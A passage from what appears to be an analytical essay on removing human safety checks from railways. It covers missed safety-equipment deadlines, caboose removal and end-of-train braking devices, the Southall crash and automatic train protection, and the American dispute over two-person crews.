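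Cayce is the closest of the three to an early removal, although the railroad had removed signals rather than a person. Until the signals were restored, safety depended on nobody making a mistake with a switch. A similar collision had happened at Granger, Wyoming, in 2016, with one minor injury. After Cayce, the NTSB proposed a simple interim measure in which the first train to reach a reset switch would approach slowly and its crew would confirm the switch's position before other trains ran at full speed. The FRA responded with a draft of a nonbinding advisory, which the NTSB classed as an unacceptable response.

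### Earlier deadlines and other late projects

Congress and federal regulators had set deadlines for railway safety equipment before, and the railroads had missed those too.

| Rule | Original deadline | Time allowed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 Act: power brakes and automatic couplers | January 1, 1898 | 4 years 10 months | Regulator allowed until August 1900, 53 percent longer |
| 1922 order: automatic train control | January 1, 1925 | 2 years 6 months | 24 of 45 railroads had finished a year later |
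| 2008 law: PTC | December 31, 2015 | 7 years 2 months | Finished in December 2020, 69 percent longer |

*An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, which the U.S. Congress passed in 1893, was meant to end the dangerous work of brakemen controlling a train's speed with hand brakes and workers going between cars to uncouple them. The law let the Interstate Commerce Commission, then the regulator, extend the deadline for good cause. The commission granted two more years on December 23, 1897, nine days before the deadline, according to *Extension of time to comply with sec. 1 and 2*, an entry in the Monthly Catalog, the government's list of its publications. Two years later it added seven months, according to another entry, *Application of railroad companies for further extension of time*. The delay had more to do with money than technology. According to the Federal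 Railroad Administration's *Milestones in Railroad Safety*, the railroads could not afford to withdraw the cars that lacked the equipment in hard economic times.

The 1922 order has more in common with PTC. The commission told 49 railroads to each install automatic train control on one division of their passenger networks, and later excused a few. *Train Control Progress in 1925*, an article in the trade journal *Railway Signaling*, reports that only the Santa Fe had a newly equipped division ready on the due date. Three other railroads had installed their equipment before the order.

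The commission also relaxed the specification while the railroads were working to meet it. They had complained that forcing every train to a full stop was impractical on some gradients, and in July 1924 the commission allowed a feature that let an engineer acknowledge a stop signal and pass it without automatic braking. Several railroads then changed their plans, and the Burlington dropped speed control, according to *Train Control Progress in 1924*. An employer who had counted on the original device would have received a weaker one behind schedule.

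Three railway rules are a small sample, and politicians or regulators chose the dates. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011) studied 1,471 information technology projects. The average cost overrun was 27 percent, but one project in six was an extreme case, and those projects averaged overruns of 200 percent on cost and almost 70 percent on schedule. PTC ran late by about the same proportion as those extreme cases, while its estimated cost rose much less, from just over $10 billion to about $14 billion. Flyvbjerg and Budzier selected the extreme cases by cost, so their figures do not show how many projects run 70 percent late. The figures do show that very long delays are a real risk, and such delays strongly affect the break-even calculation. A railroad that had dropped a crew member at the start of 2016, trusting the date in the law, could have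 run trains for almost five years with neither the person nor PTC.

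## The caboose and the device that replaced it

The device that replaced the caboose crew was ready on time but did less than the crew had. The caboose was the car at the back of a freight train where the conductor and sometimes a brakeman rode. According to a 1985 letter from the National Transportation Safety Board, the FRA rejected the idea of moving conductors to the locomotive in 1979, because trains needed them in the caboose. During the 1980s the railroads removed cabooses anyway and replaced them with the end-of-train device, a radio unit on the last car.

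Removing the caboose did not always mean a smaller crew. A train that ran away in California in 1996 had an engineer, a conductor and a brakeman, all in the locomotive. Nobody was at the back, where a person could have watched the train and stopped it.

### How a blocked pipe disables the brakes

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Two-Way End-of-Train Telemetry Devices* (1997) explains how a train's air brakes work. A pipe runs the length of the train, with flexible hoses between the cars, and the locomotive fills it with compressed air. To brake, the engineer lets air out at the front. As the drop in pressure travels back along the train, a valve on each car applies that car's brakes. If a hose bursts, the air escapes and the brakes go on automatically, which is why railroaders call the system fail-safe.

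If a kinked hose or closed valve blocks the air line between two cars, the air behind the blockage stays under pressure when the engineer lets air out at the front, so only the cars ahead of it brake. An emergency application from the rear lets air out at that end too, so pressure falls on both sides of the blockage and every car brakes.

Whether the train can stop without help from the rear depends on where the blockage is. Let s be the slope, b the braking force of all the cars together as a share of the train's weight, f the fraction of cars that respond, and d the braking force of the locomotives on the same scale. If we ignore friction, the train slows down only if

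fb + d > s.

Suppose a train is descending a 3 percent slope, and its cars can supply braking force equal to 4 percent of the train's weight and its locomotives another 2 percent. With every car braking, the train has twice the force it needs to hold its speed. If only a sixth of the cars respond, the total falls to about 2.7 percent, and the train gains speed even with all its working brakes fully applied.

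A brake test before the descent may not reveal the danger of a blocked brake pipe, because the pipe may still be clear at the summit. The cars pull against each other on the way up and press together on the way down, and the Federal Railroad Administration thought this pressure could cause the blockage.

### A task-by-task comparison

One way to check whether a device does the same job as a person is to list each of the person's tasks and what will do it afterwards. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Derailment of Freight Train H-BALT1-31* (1996) contains such a list for the caboose crew, though the board made it years after the cabooses had gone. The table shows how the two kinds of end-of-train device compare on those tasks.

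| Caboose crew's task | One-way device | Two-way device | Other replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a light at the rear | Yes | Yes | |
| Report brake pressure at the rear | Yes | Yes | |
| Apply the emergency brake from the rear | No | Yes, if armed | Locomotive at or near the rear |
| Watch for overheated axle bearings and dragging equipment | No | No | Trackside detectors |
| Watch for shifted loads | No | No | Detectors at some sites, inspection from the ground |

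The NTSB concluded that the one-way device and the trackside detectors replaced every function of the caboose except applying the emergency brake. But its own list of those functions included spotting shifted loads, for which it named no replacement.

A "yes" in the table can also cover different checks. When a train stopped at an intermediate yard, railroads normally had to check that the brakes on the last car applied and released. A crew with an end-of-train device only had to see the pressure fall and start to recover, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1990). Pressure is usually a good guide to what the brakes are doing, but it is less direct than looking at them.

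In 1986 the Railroad Commission of Texas ordered cabooses on most trains longer than 2,000 feet unless technology covered the crew's work. Trains carrying certain hazardous materials had to keep the caboose in any case. *Missouri Pacific Railroad v. Railroad Commission of Texas* (Nowlin, 1987) lists the exemption's requirements for other trains: trackside detectors at most 30 miles apart, further detectors for shifted loads, a rear unit reporting motion and brake pressure, and a device to measure the train's length. Although the commission was trying to preserve cabooses, it overlooked the task that later mattered most, braking from the rear, and did not require any means of doing it.

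### The case for removing the caboose

The arguments for removing the caboose concerned both money and safety. At a 1987 hearing of the Montana Legislature, Senator Keating said that changing the state's caboose law would make Montana look friendlier to business, and asked the committee to consider safety as well as economics. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1987) noted that removing the caboose made rear-end collisions less dangerous for railroad staff, because nobody was sitting where the following train would hit.

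Caboose crews did not always use the brake. In July 1979, a Union Pacific train derailed at Granite, Wyoming, after a closed valve cut off the brakes behind the sixth car. According to the NTSB, the crew in the caboose could have stopped the train but did nothing. A fair comparison would therefore credit the caboose only with the runaways its crew would actually have stopped. Nobody seems to have estimated that number.

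The early record without cabooses was also encouraging. The FRA called it "relatively favorable" and recalled that when Congress began hearings in 1991, supporters of two-way devices struggled to name accidents the devices would have prevented. The share of dangerous events that only the human catches (h in the break-even sum) looked very small.

### Two regulators, a year apart

In May 1986 the FRA added one-way devices to its brake rules but decided not to require two-way devices, because it saw no demonstrated need to brake from the rear, two-way devices would cost much more, and no manufacturer was selling them. It promised to keep the matter under review.

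The federal rules also limited what states could require. Nowlin blocked the Texas requirement, ruling that federal law overrode it. In *Burlington Northern Railroad Company* (1989), a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against Minnesota's caboose law because the FRA had already regulated rear markers and brakes. Minnesota therefore could not keep a crew member at the rear of trains, even though the device the federal rules accepted did less than a person.

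As a first step, the Canadian Transport Commission ordered the railways in September 1985 to test the reliability of end-of-train systems and to record some of what caboose crews did, so that it could analyse how the crews contributed to safety. CP Rail (1986), one of the two large Canadian railways, reported that the tests covered about 700,000 kilometres of track in varied weather and terrain, and was confident that the results would support removing the caboose.

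A panel then sat for 54 days and heard 232 witnesses. According to OKthePK.ca's *Cabooseless Trains Permitted by RTC* (1988), a reprint from CP Rail's staff newspaper, it decided in December 1987 that railways could remove cabooses without additional overall risk if they met 37 conditions. These included:

- emergency braking from the rear, and a device to measure distance
- a working trackside detector or an inspection by an employee at least every 96.5 kilometres
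- limits on the order of cars in the train, especially those carrying dangerous goods
- no departure from a crew-change point unless every part of the end-of-train system worked
- a limit of 40 kilometres an hour if any part failed on the way

People still did some of the inspection. Transport Canada's *Rule R-41300 1.22* (1990) required at least two qualified people, one on each side of the track, to look over trains without cabooses as they passed through crew-change points.

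Canadian railways began running trains without cabooses only in June 1990, according to a hobbyist's account, Trackside Treasure's *Cabooseless operations display train* (2008). By then they could buy the device. The president of one manufacturer had told the NTSB that his company was marketing a two-way model for Canadian railways when no American railroad used one. The Canadian condition probably helped create that market. If so, the lack of a product in 1986 was a weaker reason for doing without one than it seemed.

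The American removal of the caboose belongs in class 2 because the replacement worked but did less than the crew had done. If we consider only the emergency brake, it belongs in class 1, because nothing replaced the valve in the caboose. The Canadian removal is close to class 4, although the panel reached its finding before the railways had run the complete arrangement in daily service.

### Helena and Cajon Pass

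On February 2, 1989, in extreme cold, a crew stopped a 49-car train on a mountain above Helena, Montana, and uncoupled the locomotives to rearrange them. The cars rolled back down the mountain and hit another set of locomotives in the town. Hazardous materials leaked, burned and exploded, and about 3,500 people had to leave their homes.

The train had a one-way device. When another engineer applied the brakes before the uncoupling, the display kept showing 75 pounds per square inch at the rear. The road engineer assumed the device had frozen or stopped transmitting and did not consider that the brakes might have failed to apply. The NTSB blamed the crew mainly for leaving the train without setting the emergency brakes and hand brakes. It also recommended two-way devices on every train without a caboose, because the engineer could have used one to check the transmitter and try braking from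 the rear.

The Helena accident is weaker evidence for the device than its prominence suggests. The NTSB doubted that a two-way device would have stopped the cars once they were moving. The FRA later judged that the device was unlikely to have prevented the accident, because air had already been leaking slowly from the pipe.

In September 1992 Congress ordered the FRA to issue a rule on two-way devices by the end of 1993, and gave railroads up to four years after that to install them. The FRA did not publish a proposal until September 1994, and the proposal combined the devices with a general revision of the brake rules, which many railroads and others opposed. Its last public hearing on the proposal ended in Washington on December 14, 1994.

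That same morning, a Santa Fe train ran out of control down Cajon Pass in California and hit the back of a standing coal train. Two crew members jumped and were injured. Something had blocked the brake pipe between the third and fourth cars. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* of December 15, 1995, stated that a two-way device would have prevented the collision. It urged the FRA to separate the rule on these devices from its other brake rules and finish it at once, and warned that similar runaways would continue until the rule was in effect.

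The FRA replied on February 1, 1996, that it agreed. Early that day another Santa Fe train had run away in almost the same place. This train had a two-way device, but nobody had managed to arm it (link it by radio to the unit in the locomotive). The engineer had tried in the yard at Barstow and got an error message. He told the worker at the rear, who said "Okay". The train then stood for more than four hours, but nobody looked for the fault. Santa Fe's instructions allowed the train to leave with the device unarmed, and engineers said they had often gone down the pass without a working two-way device.

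On the descent, the engineer put the brakes into emergency, but the display still showed pressure at the rear. The one-way part of the device was working, so the crew could see that the back of the train had not braked, but they could do nothing about it. The train derailed on a curve, killing the conductor and the brakeman and seriously injuring the engineer.

The NTSB never found the blockage, but its simulation suggested a location between the fifth and ninth cars. With at least three locomotives braking through their motors, 16 cars with working brakes would have been enough to stop the train or get it round the curve, but nine were too few even with four locomotives.

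Five days later, the Federal Railroad Administration issued its *Emergency Order Requiring Capability to Initiate Emergency Application of Air Brakes*, which applied to Santa Fe's westbound freight trains through the pass. The railroad could comply by using a tested and armed two-way device, a staffed locomotive at the rear, a radio-controlled locomotive in the rear third of the train, or an occupied caboose with a working brake valve. Only the first method needed the new device, so the shortage of devices that the railroad had cited did not justify sending trains down the pass with no way of braking from the rear. The NTSB thought that issuing the same order after its December letter might have prevented the second accident.

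### The rule and its cost

The national rule took effect on July 1, 1997, eleven years after the FRA had accepted one-way devices. It covered most freight trains that ran faster than 30 miles an hour or on steep grades. If the device failed on the way, the train could go no faster than 30 miles an hour, and on the steepest grades it needed another way to brake from the rear. Although the rule was three years late, the equipment was still on time, because Congress had expected railroads to have until the end of 1997 to install it.

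Trains with an occupied caboose were exempt from the requirement to carry a two-way end-of-train device. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Two-Way End-of-Train Telemetry Devices and Certain Passenger Train Operations* (1998) added a similar exemption for passenger trains with a brake valve at the rear, if a crew member could reach the valve and had radio contact with the engineer. The regulator treated the person and the device as interchangeable for one task, applying the brakes from the rear of the train.

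According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Power Brake Regulations* (1996), the agency's earlier proposals had identified 11 accidents that two-way devices might have prevented. The same notice listed 26, which the agency cut to 16 after railroads and others had commented and it had checked each accident against the terms of the final rule. Those 16 accidents, which happened between March 1991 and February 1996, killed four people and injured more than 60. Nine involved a blocked brake pipe. The agency estimated a 90 percent chance that a two-way device would have worked in twelve of the cases and a 50 percent chance in the other four, which comes to about 13 accidents prevented in five years.

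Even so, the device failed the agency's own cost-benefit test. Over 20 years it would cost about $264 million and prevent about $92 million of harm. This gives some support to the 1986 decision, since restoring the lost function would cost nearly three times what it saved. That ratio is just within a British rule of thumb, under which a safety measure may cost up to three times its benefit when workers are at risk.

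The FRA went ahead because Congress had told it to, and because it thought past accidents understated the danger. It cited a train that ran away into San Bernardino, below Cajon Pass, in May 1989. The crash killed two employees and two residents. Thirteen days later a petrol pipeline at the site, which the crash or the clean-up may have damaged, burst and killed two more people. A two-way device would not have prevented that accident, but a blocked brake pipe could have led to the same result. The agency argued that it would be irresponsible to wait for an accident bad enough to raise the estimated benefits above the costs.

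### No accident comparison between the countries

No study seems to have compared runaways in the United States and Canada during the years when only Canada required rear braking. The Canadian panel made such a study easier by ordering that accident reports state whether a train had a caboose. In 1996 the FRA asked whether removing the speed limit for trains with failed devices had made Canadian railways less safe. A union official replied that the limit still applied, because the railways had moved it into their own operating instructions.

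There may be too few accidents for the comparison to show much. The FRA estimated that two-way devices could prevent about three American accidents a year. If Canada had a tenth of the American traffic and the same risk, it would expect about two such accidents without the devices in the seven years from mid-1990 to mid-1997, with about a one-in-eight chance of having none. Differences in terrain, weather and train length would make the result even less clear. The comparison therefore shows that the rules differed but doesn't measure their effect on safety.

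Canada also dropped some of its conditions in November 1990, when the government revoked the clause that required a rear information system, rear braking and a flashing red light on trains without cabooses, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Rail transportation safety recommendation R96-12* (1996). The railways kept the speed limit in their instructions, but some trains ran without the light. In October 1994 a freight train near Toronto ran into the back of a stationary train that had no rear light. Nobody was hurt, and the moving train had been going much faster than the rules for that stretch allowed. The safety board thought a light might have prompted the crew to slow down, and asked the government to reconsider. Transport Canada declined because the missing light had not caused the accident. By 2006 the two large railways had voluntarily replaced more than 90 percent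 of their unlit devices.

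## The second driver and the Southall crash

Until September 1996, Great Western's expresses to and from London had two drivers in the cab whenever they ran above 110 mph. The company then moved to one driver. Its trains already carried a device that could do more than a second driver to stop a train at a red signal. But on September 19, 1997, an express running with the device switched off passed a red signal at Southall, in west London, and hit a freight train, killing seven people.

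### AWS and ATP

British main-line signals show green when the line is clear and red for stop. On fast lines, a double yellow and then a single yellow warn the driver that a red is coming.

The Automatic Warning System (AWS) draws the driver's attention to these signals. The train passes over magnets between the rails a short distance before each signal. A bell rings in the cab if the signal is green, and a horn sounds if it is yellow or red. When the horn sounds, the brakes come on unless the driver presses a button within a few seconds. A yellow and black disc then stays on display as a reminder that the driver has pressed it. AWS protects well against a driver who has fallen asleep or is looking elsewhere. It is weaker against one who presses the button out of habit, because the horn makes the same sound for every signal that isn't green, and a driver who has acknowledged it can carry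 on at full speed.

Automatic Train Protection (ATP) monitors the driver's response. Equipment in the track transmits the state of the signals ahead to the train, and an onboard computer calculates a braking curve, much as positive train control does in the United States. If the driver exceeds the curve, the computer applies the brakes. Clement (1999) explained in *Warning system `not the answer to trains safety'*, a newspaper report on the Southall inquiry, that ATP slows a train at yellow signals and stops it at red, and that the driver cannot override it.

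A second driver and AWS were both backups for the first driver's attention. ATP works even if nobody in the cab is paying attention, so a company might reasonably have preferred it to a second driver.

### The promise after Clapham

In December 1988, a collision near Clapham Junction in south London killed 35 people. The cause was faulty signal wiring, which automatic train protection (ATP) could not have corrected. But Anthony Hidden, the judge who led the inquiry, also welcomed British Rail's commitment to fit ATP on much of its network and wanted the work finished within five years of choosing a design.

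British Rail first piloted ATP on two routes, the Great Western main line and the Chiltern line. In 1995 the government accepted that fitting it nationally would cost far more than the safety benefit could justify. The Great Western pilot continued, so the company still had the equipment on its trains, but it was no longer part of a national programme. Managers also have less reason to keep every driver trained during a trial than when they face a deadline.

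The industry had meanwhile split up. Railtrack owned the track and signals, and separate companies ran the trains. Clement reported that most observers blamed the lack of a single authority that could insist on the use of ATP.

### Two risk assessments

Two consultancies assessed the risks of running the fast trains with one driver. In 1995, EQE rated ATP a better safeguard than a second driver. In 1996, DNV did not consider what would happen if a train ran with its safety equipment isolated (switched off, usually because of a fault).

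EQE's ranking is easy to accept for a train with ATP switched on. For a fleet, it also depends on how often ATP is on. Let a be the share of missed signals that ATP catches when it is working, q the share of journeys on which it is working, and m the share that a second driver would catch. ATP is the better replacement on average only if

qa > m.

Suppose ATP catches 99 in 100 missed signals and a second driver catches 80. ATP then has to be on for at least 81 percent of journeys to match the second driver. If the second driver catches only 30, ATP has to be on for just over 30 percent. A company that wanted to rely on EQE's ranking therefore needed a record of how often its drivers used ATP, as well as a comparison of what the two safeguards could do.

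DNV's omission matters for a different reason, which is that a second driver prevents more errors when AWS is isolated. Suppose drivers on their own would miss 1,000 warnings, AWS alerts them in time to 900 of these, and a second driver catches half of whatever remains. The second driver then prevents 50 errors when AWS is working and 500 when it is isolated, ten times as many.

This may not have changed DNV's overall answer. If AWS is isolated on one journey in a hundred, the average number of errors the second driver prevents rises only from 50 to about 55. But a railway can make a different decision for a train it knows, before departure, has no working AWS. It can hold that train back, slow it down or put a second person in the cab. An assessment that assumes working equipment gives managers no reason to plan these measures.

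### September 19, 1997

The train was the 10.32 from Swansea to London Paddington. In *Failure of safety system and back-up led 10.32 to disaster*, a newspaper report from the days after the crash, Sengupta and Jury wrote that the driver took over at Cardiff, where the log book already recorded AWS as isolated. They said normal procedure was for such a train to continue to its destination and come out of service there.

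The ATP on the train was operational, but it was not switched on because Great Western had not kept up driver training and lacked drivers with a current qualification to use it. Like the unarmed brake device at Cajon Pass, it was installed but gave no protection.

At Southall, a red signal protected a freight train that was crossing the fast lines ahead of the express. The driver of the express passed the double yellow and single yellow signals without slowing. He braked when he saw the red, but by then the train was too close to stop.

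The express had three possible defences against a driver missing a signal: AWS, ATP and, until the year before, a second driver. By the time of the crash, no train had a second driver, and a lack of qualified drivers could keep ATP off for long periods. During those periods, a single AWS fault was enough to leave the driver with no backup. If each defence had instead been missing independently on one journey in twenty, all three would have been missing together on only one journey in 8,000.

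### Whether a second driver would have prevented the crash

John Uff, an engineer and barrister, led the public inquiry and reported in 2000. He found that two men in the cab would probably have prevented the accident and that EQE's apparent reliance on ATP had been misplaced, but he declined to call single manning a cause of the crash.

These findings are compatible. Many things would have prevented the crash, including a later departure for the freight train, and an inquiry has to decide whose absence to count as a cause. A company may also withdraw a safeguard properly and then fail to maintain the others. But the first finding is more useful to someone deciding whether to remove a human check, because the check's value depends on the accidents the person would have stopped, whether or not an investigator later lists the person's absence as a cause.

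The word "probably" also matters, because a second driver might have been looking away too, or might have assumed that a colleague who had not yet braked was about to. At 125 mph a train covers a mile in 29 seconds, so one driver would have had little time to doubt the other and speak up.

Second drivers can also cause errors, mostly by distracting the person at the controls. The inquiry had evidence that this kind of distraction accounted for 1.3 percent of signals passed at danger, the railway's term for running past a red signal. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many trains had two drivers. If two-driver trains made up 2 percent of journeys and passed red signals about as often as other trains, distraction would account for around two-thirds of the red signals they passed. At 20 percent of journeys, it would account for about one in fifteen.

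The figure also excludes the red signals that trains did not pass because a second driver called them out. The 1.3 percent is good evidence that a second driver has a drawback, but it cannot show whether the drawback outweighed the benefit. It covers all signals passed at danger, many of which are short overruns at low speed, whereas Great Western had a second driver for the fastest trains, on which a missed signal is most dangerous.

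Five hours before the Southall crash, Sengupta and Jury reported, a Great Western express from Exeter was wrongly routed into an occupied platform at Paddington. Its driver saw the carriages ahead and stopped, avoiding a collision "by a matter of seconds". The incident shows that a driver can catch someone else's mistake by looking out of the window, but not what a second driver would have added, because the driver who stopped the train was the one at the controls.

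### The dispute over the 1996 agreement

Within days, people were arguing about whether Great Western should have had ATP working before it moved to one driver. Transport insiders told Sengupta and Jury they had understood that ATP would be fully implemented once the unions agreed to single manning above 110 mph. A Great Western spokeswoman denied that this had been a condition. She said the agreement had followed an examination by independent safety assessors and Railtrack's safety inspectorate, and that "ATP was not a requirement".

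Both accounts could be true. An agreement can leave out a condition that many of the people involved take for granted, and a consultant can rank ATP above a second driver without anyone making the second driver's removal conditional on ATP. Uff's criticism of EQE suggests that ATP was at least part of the safety reasoning, even if it was not part of the agreement. That would have been dangerous, because the expectation of ATP made removing the second driver look acceptable while nobody had to make sure that ATP was on.

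After the crash, Lew Adams, the general secretary of the drivers' union ASLEF, said the union might have to look again at the second man "where there is no ATP installed". The train at Southall had ATP installed, so a rule in those words would still have allowed it to run with one driver, as it did. To have made a difference, the rule would have had to require a second driver on any journey where ATP was not switched on or the driver was not qualified to use it.

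The case seems to fit class 3 better than class 4, because EQE had compared the second driver with ATP and the company's trains were carrying ATP. If ATP was the intended replacement, the case belongs in class 3, because ATP was installed but not in reliable use. If Great Western's account is right and the company was relying on one driver with AWS, the case looks more like a failed attempt at class 4, because the assessment of the new arrangement did not cover trains with isolated equipment and the company ran such a train.

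### After the crash

After the crash, Great Western began running trains with ATP switched on as a rule, and the industry introduced new rules for trains with isolated safety equipment. Fast trains did not return to having two drivers as the norm. Great Western finally had the arrangement that EQE had rated above a second driver. The interim period had lasted from September 1996 until after the accident, although the trains had been fitted with ATP throughout.

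Other companies' trains on the same line still had no ATP. On October 5, 1999, while the Southall inquiry was still hearing evidence, a Thames Trains commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, outside Paddington, and collided almost head-on with a Great Western express. Both drivers and 29 passengers died. According to Railway Gazette, Thames Trains had decided in 1998 not to fit its trains with ATP. In the magazine's reading, Lord Cullen's official report attributed the accident mainly to the unsafe track and signalling layout that British Rail had adopted when it remodelled the station approaches between 1989 and 1992. The report also criticised the training of the Thames driver, who had joined the industry only that February.

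Ladbroke Grove differs from Southall because nobody had removed a second driver from the Thames train to make way for ATP. But it shows the limits of fitting a safeguard to only some trains. The express had been following its signals, and its ATP could not stop another company's train from running into its path.

Clement reported that ATP would have prevented both crashes. The industry was instead planning to fit most trains with the cheaper Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which applies the brakes when a train passes a red signal, whatever the driver does. TPWS would have prevented the Ladbroke Grove collision but not the one at Southall, because the express was going too fast and the red signal was too close to the point of impact.

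The difference comes from braking distance. If emergency braking slows a train by 0.9 metres per second every second, and the brakes act instantly, a train travelling at 40 mph stops in about 180 metres. At 125 mph it needs about 1,730 metres, more than a mile. A system that brakes only when the train reaches the red signal can protect the slower train with a fairly short stretch of clear track beyond the signal, but the faster train has to start slowing at the yellow signals. Louise Christian, a lawyer for families bereaved at Southall, was anxious that the next inquiry should not overlook this.

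TPWS is now in service but still has gaps. RAIB (2025), the British rail accident investigator, examined a collision with the buffer stops at London Bridge station and found that none of the train's protection systems had intervened. TPWS was working, but the train was moving too slowly to trigger it. The other systems could not detect the driver's brief loss of alertness.

AWS can also fail in the opposite way from Southall, by applying a train's brakes when it shouldn't. Gordons LLP's *RAIB releases publication on collision between two passenger trains* (2026), a law firm's summary of an RAIB notice, describes a train that stopped unexpectedly because of such a fault. A second train passed two yellow signals and a red and hit it at about 49 mph, killing one of the drivers and injuring 162 people. The notice did not explain why the second train had failed to stop, and RAIB announced a full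 investigation.

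## One-person train crews and fewer track inspections

The Southall inquiry identified an accident that a second person in the cab would probably have prevented. American regulators found no such case among one-person crews. In *Train Crew Staffing* (2019), the notice that withdrew a proposed rule on crew size, the Federal Railroad Administration said it had reviewed 17 years of accident reports and could not determine that a larger crew would have prevented any of the accidents to one-person trains. The railroads took this as support for the view that the second person adds little. The unions relied on emergencies and close calls, which accident reports mostly leave out. Neither side could prove its case, so the outcome depended largely on which side had the burden of proof.

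### What a conductor does

The average American train crew shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s as technology took over some of the work, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). The remaining two are the engineer, who handles nearly all the controls, and the conductor, who is in charge of the crew, manages the train's cars, talks to dispatchers, and deals with unusual situations such as mechanical faults.

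A conductor can catch an engineer's mistake, but much of the job is responding when something has already gone wrong. Mike Rankin, a conductor, told a federal hearing in 2016 that he had once uncoupled his train after an accident at a level crossing so that rescuers could reach an injured teenager. A former engineer described sounding the horn and bell at a young child on the track, who did not respond. The conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive to warn the child, and the engineer credited him with saving the child's life.

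Neither story would appear in the accident records as a crash that the second person prevented. Rankin reduced the harm from an accident that still happened, and in the other case there was no accident to report. In the break-even sum, a conductor can both catch a share h of the events and lower C, the harm each event does. Accident reports measure both effects poorly.

### The railroads' case

The Association of American Railroads argued in 2016 that the government had no data showing two people to be safer than one, and that railroads were already running one-person trains safely. The association paid the consultancy Oliver Wyman for two studies. One found that one-person crews appeared at least as safe as larger ones, and the other presented Europe's one-person trains as a model for the United States. The NTSB also found too little data to show that a second qualified person in the cab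 prevents accidents. It had investigated many accidents in which both people made mistakes, but it would rarely hear about cases in which one person corrected the other.

A third study, by the consultancy ICF, was more relevant to replacing the conductor with technology. It compared one-person and two-person crews on main lines where both had positive train control (PTC), and found almost no difference in accident rates. This is the right comparison, because comparing one person with PTC to two people without it would attribute the safety benefit of PTC to removing the conductor.

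But ICF's result applied only where PTC was fully implemented. The industry submitted the study in 2016, more than four years before the railroads finished the system. PTC was still incomplete when the FRA withdrew its proposed rule in May 2019. The study also doesn't support removing conductors from the large part of the network that PTC does not cover.

### The case for keeping the conductor

The unions and other supporters of a two-person rule argued that the work was too much for one person, that unpredictable schedules made fatigue more dangerous for someone working alone, and that new technology would make the job harder. Later commenters told the FRA that engineers had to give a lot of attention to the computer screens in their cabs. If so, PTC reduces the harm from some errors but makes others more likely, and the conductor helps with the errors that PTC makes more likely.

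The FRA eventually agreed that PTC does not do all of a conductor's work, and listed eight safety functions that the system does not perform. It also cited planned and unplanned outages, startup failures, and malfunctions. If the FRA is right, replacing the conductor with PTC would be a class 2 removal when the system is working, because it does less than the conductor, and a class 3 removal during an outage.

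Some freight trains are now nearly three miles long, which the FRA said makes them more complex to operate safely. A conductor needs about an hour to walk to the back of such a train. This is a good reason to have someone besides the engineer available, but not necessarily on board. The railroads argue that a conductor in a truck may arrive sooner where a road runs beside the track. The case for a second person in the cab is stronger for hazards that allow only seconds or minutes to respond, such as an engineer who collapses or a child on the line.

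The agency's accident trend is less convincing. The Federal Railroad Administration's 2024 final rule, *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements*, reports that accidents caused by human factors rose 41 percent, from 0.95 per million train miles in 2013 to 1.34 in 2022. The largest railroads run all their main-line trains with at least two people, so most of these accidents presumably happened to crews of two or more. The rise may mean that the work is getting harder and that this is a bad time to remove anyone, but it could equally mean that a second person prevents fewer errors than the unions believe.

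### Lac-Mégantic

In July 2013, a train carrying crude oil derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The explosions and fires killed 47 people and forced 2,000 others to leave their homes. The train's only crew member had left it unattended without securing it properly.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that one person could have applied enough hand brakes within a reasonable time. A proper test of whether the brakes would hold could have prevented the accident. The board also criticised the railway's poor safety culture. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's summary of the report, the board could not conclude that the one-person crew had contributed to the accident, which might have been just as likely with a larger crew working in the same culture.

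That is different from concluding that it had not contributed. The finding about the hand brakes shows that one person could do the job. It does not show whether a colleague would have noticed that the job was only half done, a question the Southall inquiry answered with "probably". In 2019 the FRA nevertheless treated the Canadian report as showing "no direct causal connection" between the accident and crew size.

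Five years later, in its 2024 rule, the Federal Railroad Administration put more weight on hand brakes. It said that a person working alone could not use them to secure a train without violating American brake regulations, which require a procedure for verifying that the hand brakes hold the train once the air brakes are released. It added that an accident would not prove a second person unnecessary just because that person had also failed to set enough brakes.

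Another accident in 2013 seemed to support the case for larger crews. At Casselton, North Dakota, an oil train hit a derailed grain train, and crew members took what the FRA called heroic action to keep the fire from spreading. In 2019 the agency decided that one trained person, technology and a good emergency plan might have done the same. That depends on how quickly help can arrive, because a fire can spread in the meantime.

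### A proposal, a withdrawal and a court ruling

A month after Lac-Mégantic, the FRA asked an advisory committee of railroads, unions and others to study crew size. The committee's working group met five times and reached no agreement. In March 2016 the agency proposed a two-person minimum with exceptions, but admitted it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were safer or less safe. About 1,545 of the nearly 1,600 commenters wanted some kind of crew requirement. Most were individuals, largely current or former crew members, who had jobs as well as safety at stake. The railroads stood to save on wages.

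When the FRA withdrew its proposed crew rule in 2019, it cited the lack of data as a reason not to regulate. It had never tracked how many miles trains ran with one-person or two-person crews, so it could not calculate an accident rate for either. It also said that the rule would hold back automation.

The agency also declared that its decision overrode all state laws on crew size, which by its count existed in nine states. It was therefore removing legal protection for the second crew member, although it said it was leaving the matter to the railroads. It expected the railroads to examine the safety of any crew cuts through their risk reduction programmes, in which each company identifies its hazards and plans how to control them. The state laws were to go immediately, but the rule requiring large freight railroads to have these programmes was still a proposal, so this safeguard had reached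 only the first stage of readiness. The FRA did not issue the rule until February 2020.

In 2021 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit struck down the withdrawal. It treated the withdrawal as a nationwide authorisation of one-person crews, and held that the FRA had neither answered the safety concerns in the comments nor justified overriding the states. The FRA had cited a lack of data as its reason for not requiring two people, and the court held that this lack of data could not justify allowing one-person crews everywhere.

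### The "as safe or safer" test

The FRA's April 2024 rule makes two-person crews the default. Small and regional railroads may keep one-person freight operations that were at least two years old when the rule took effect, including those carrying hazardous materials. They may also start new one-person operations that don't carry the most dangerous cargoes. In both cases they must notify the agency, adopt rules for communication and emergencies, and fit an alerter, a device that sounds alarms and then stops the train if the engineer does nothing for a set time.

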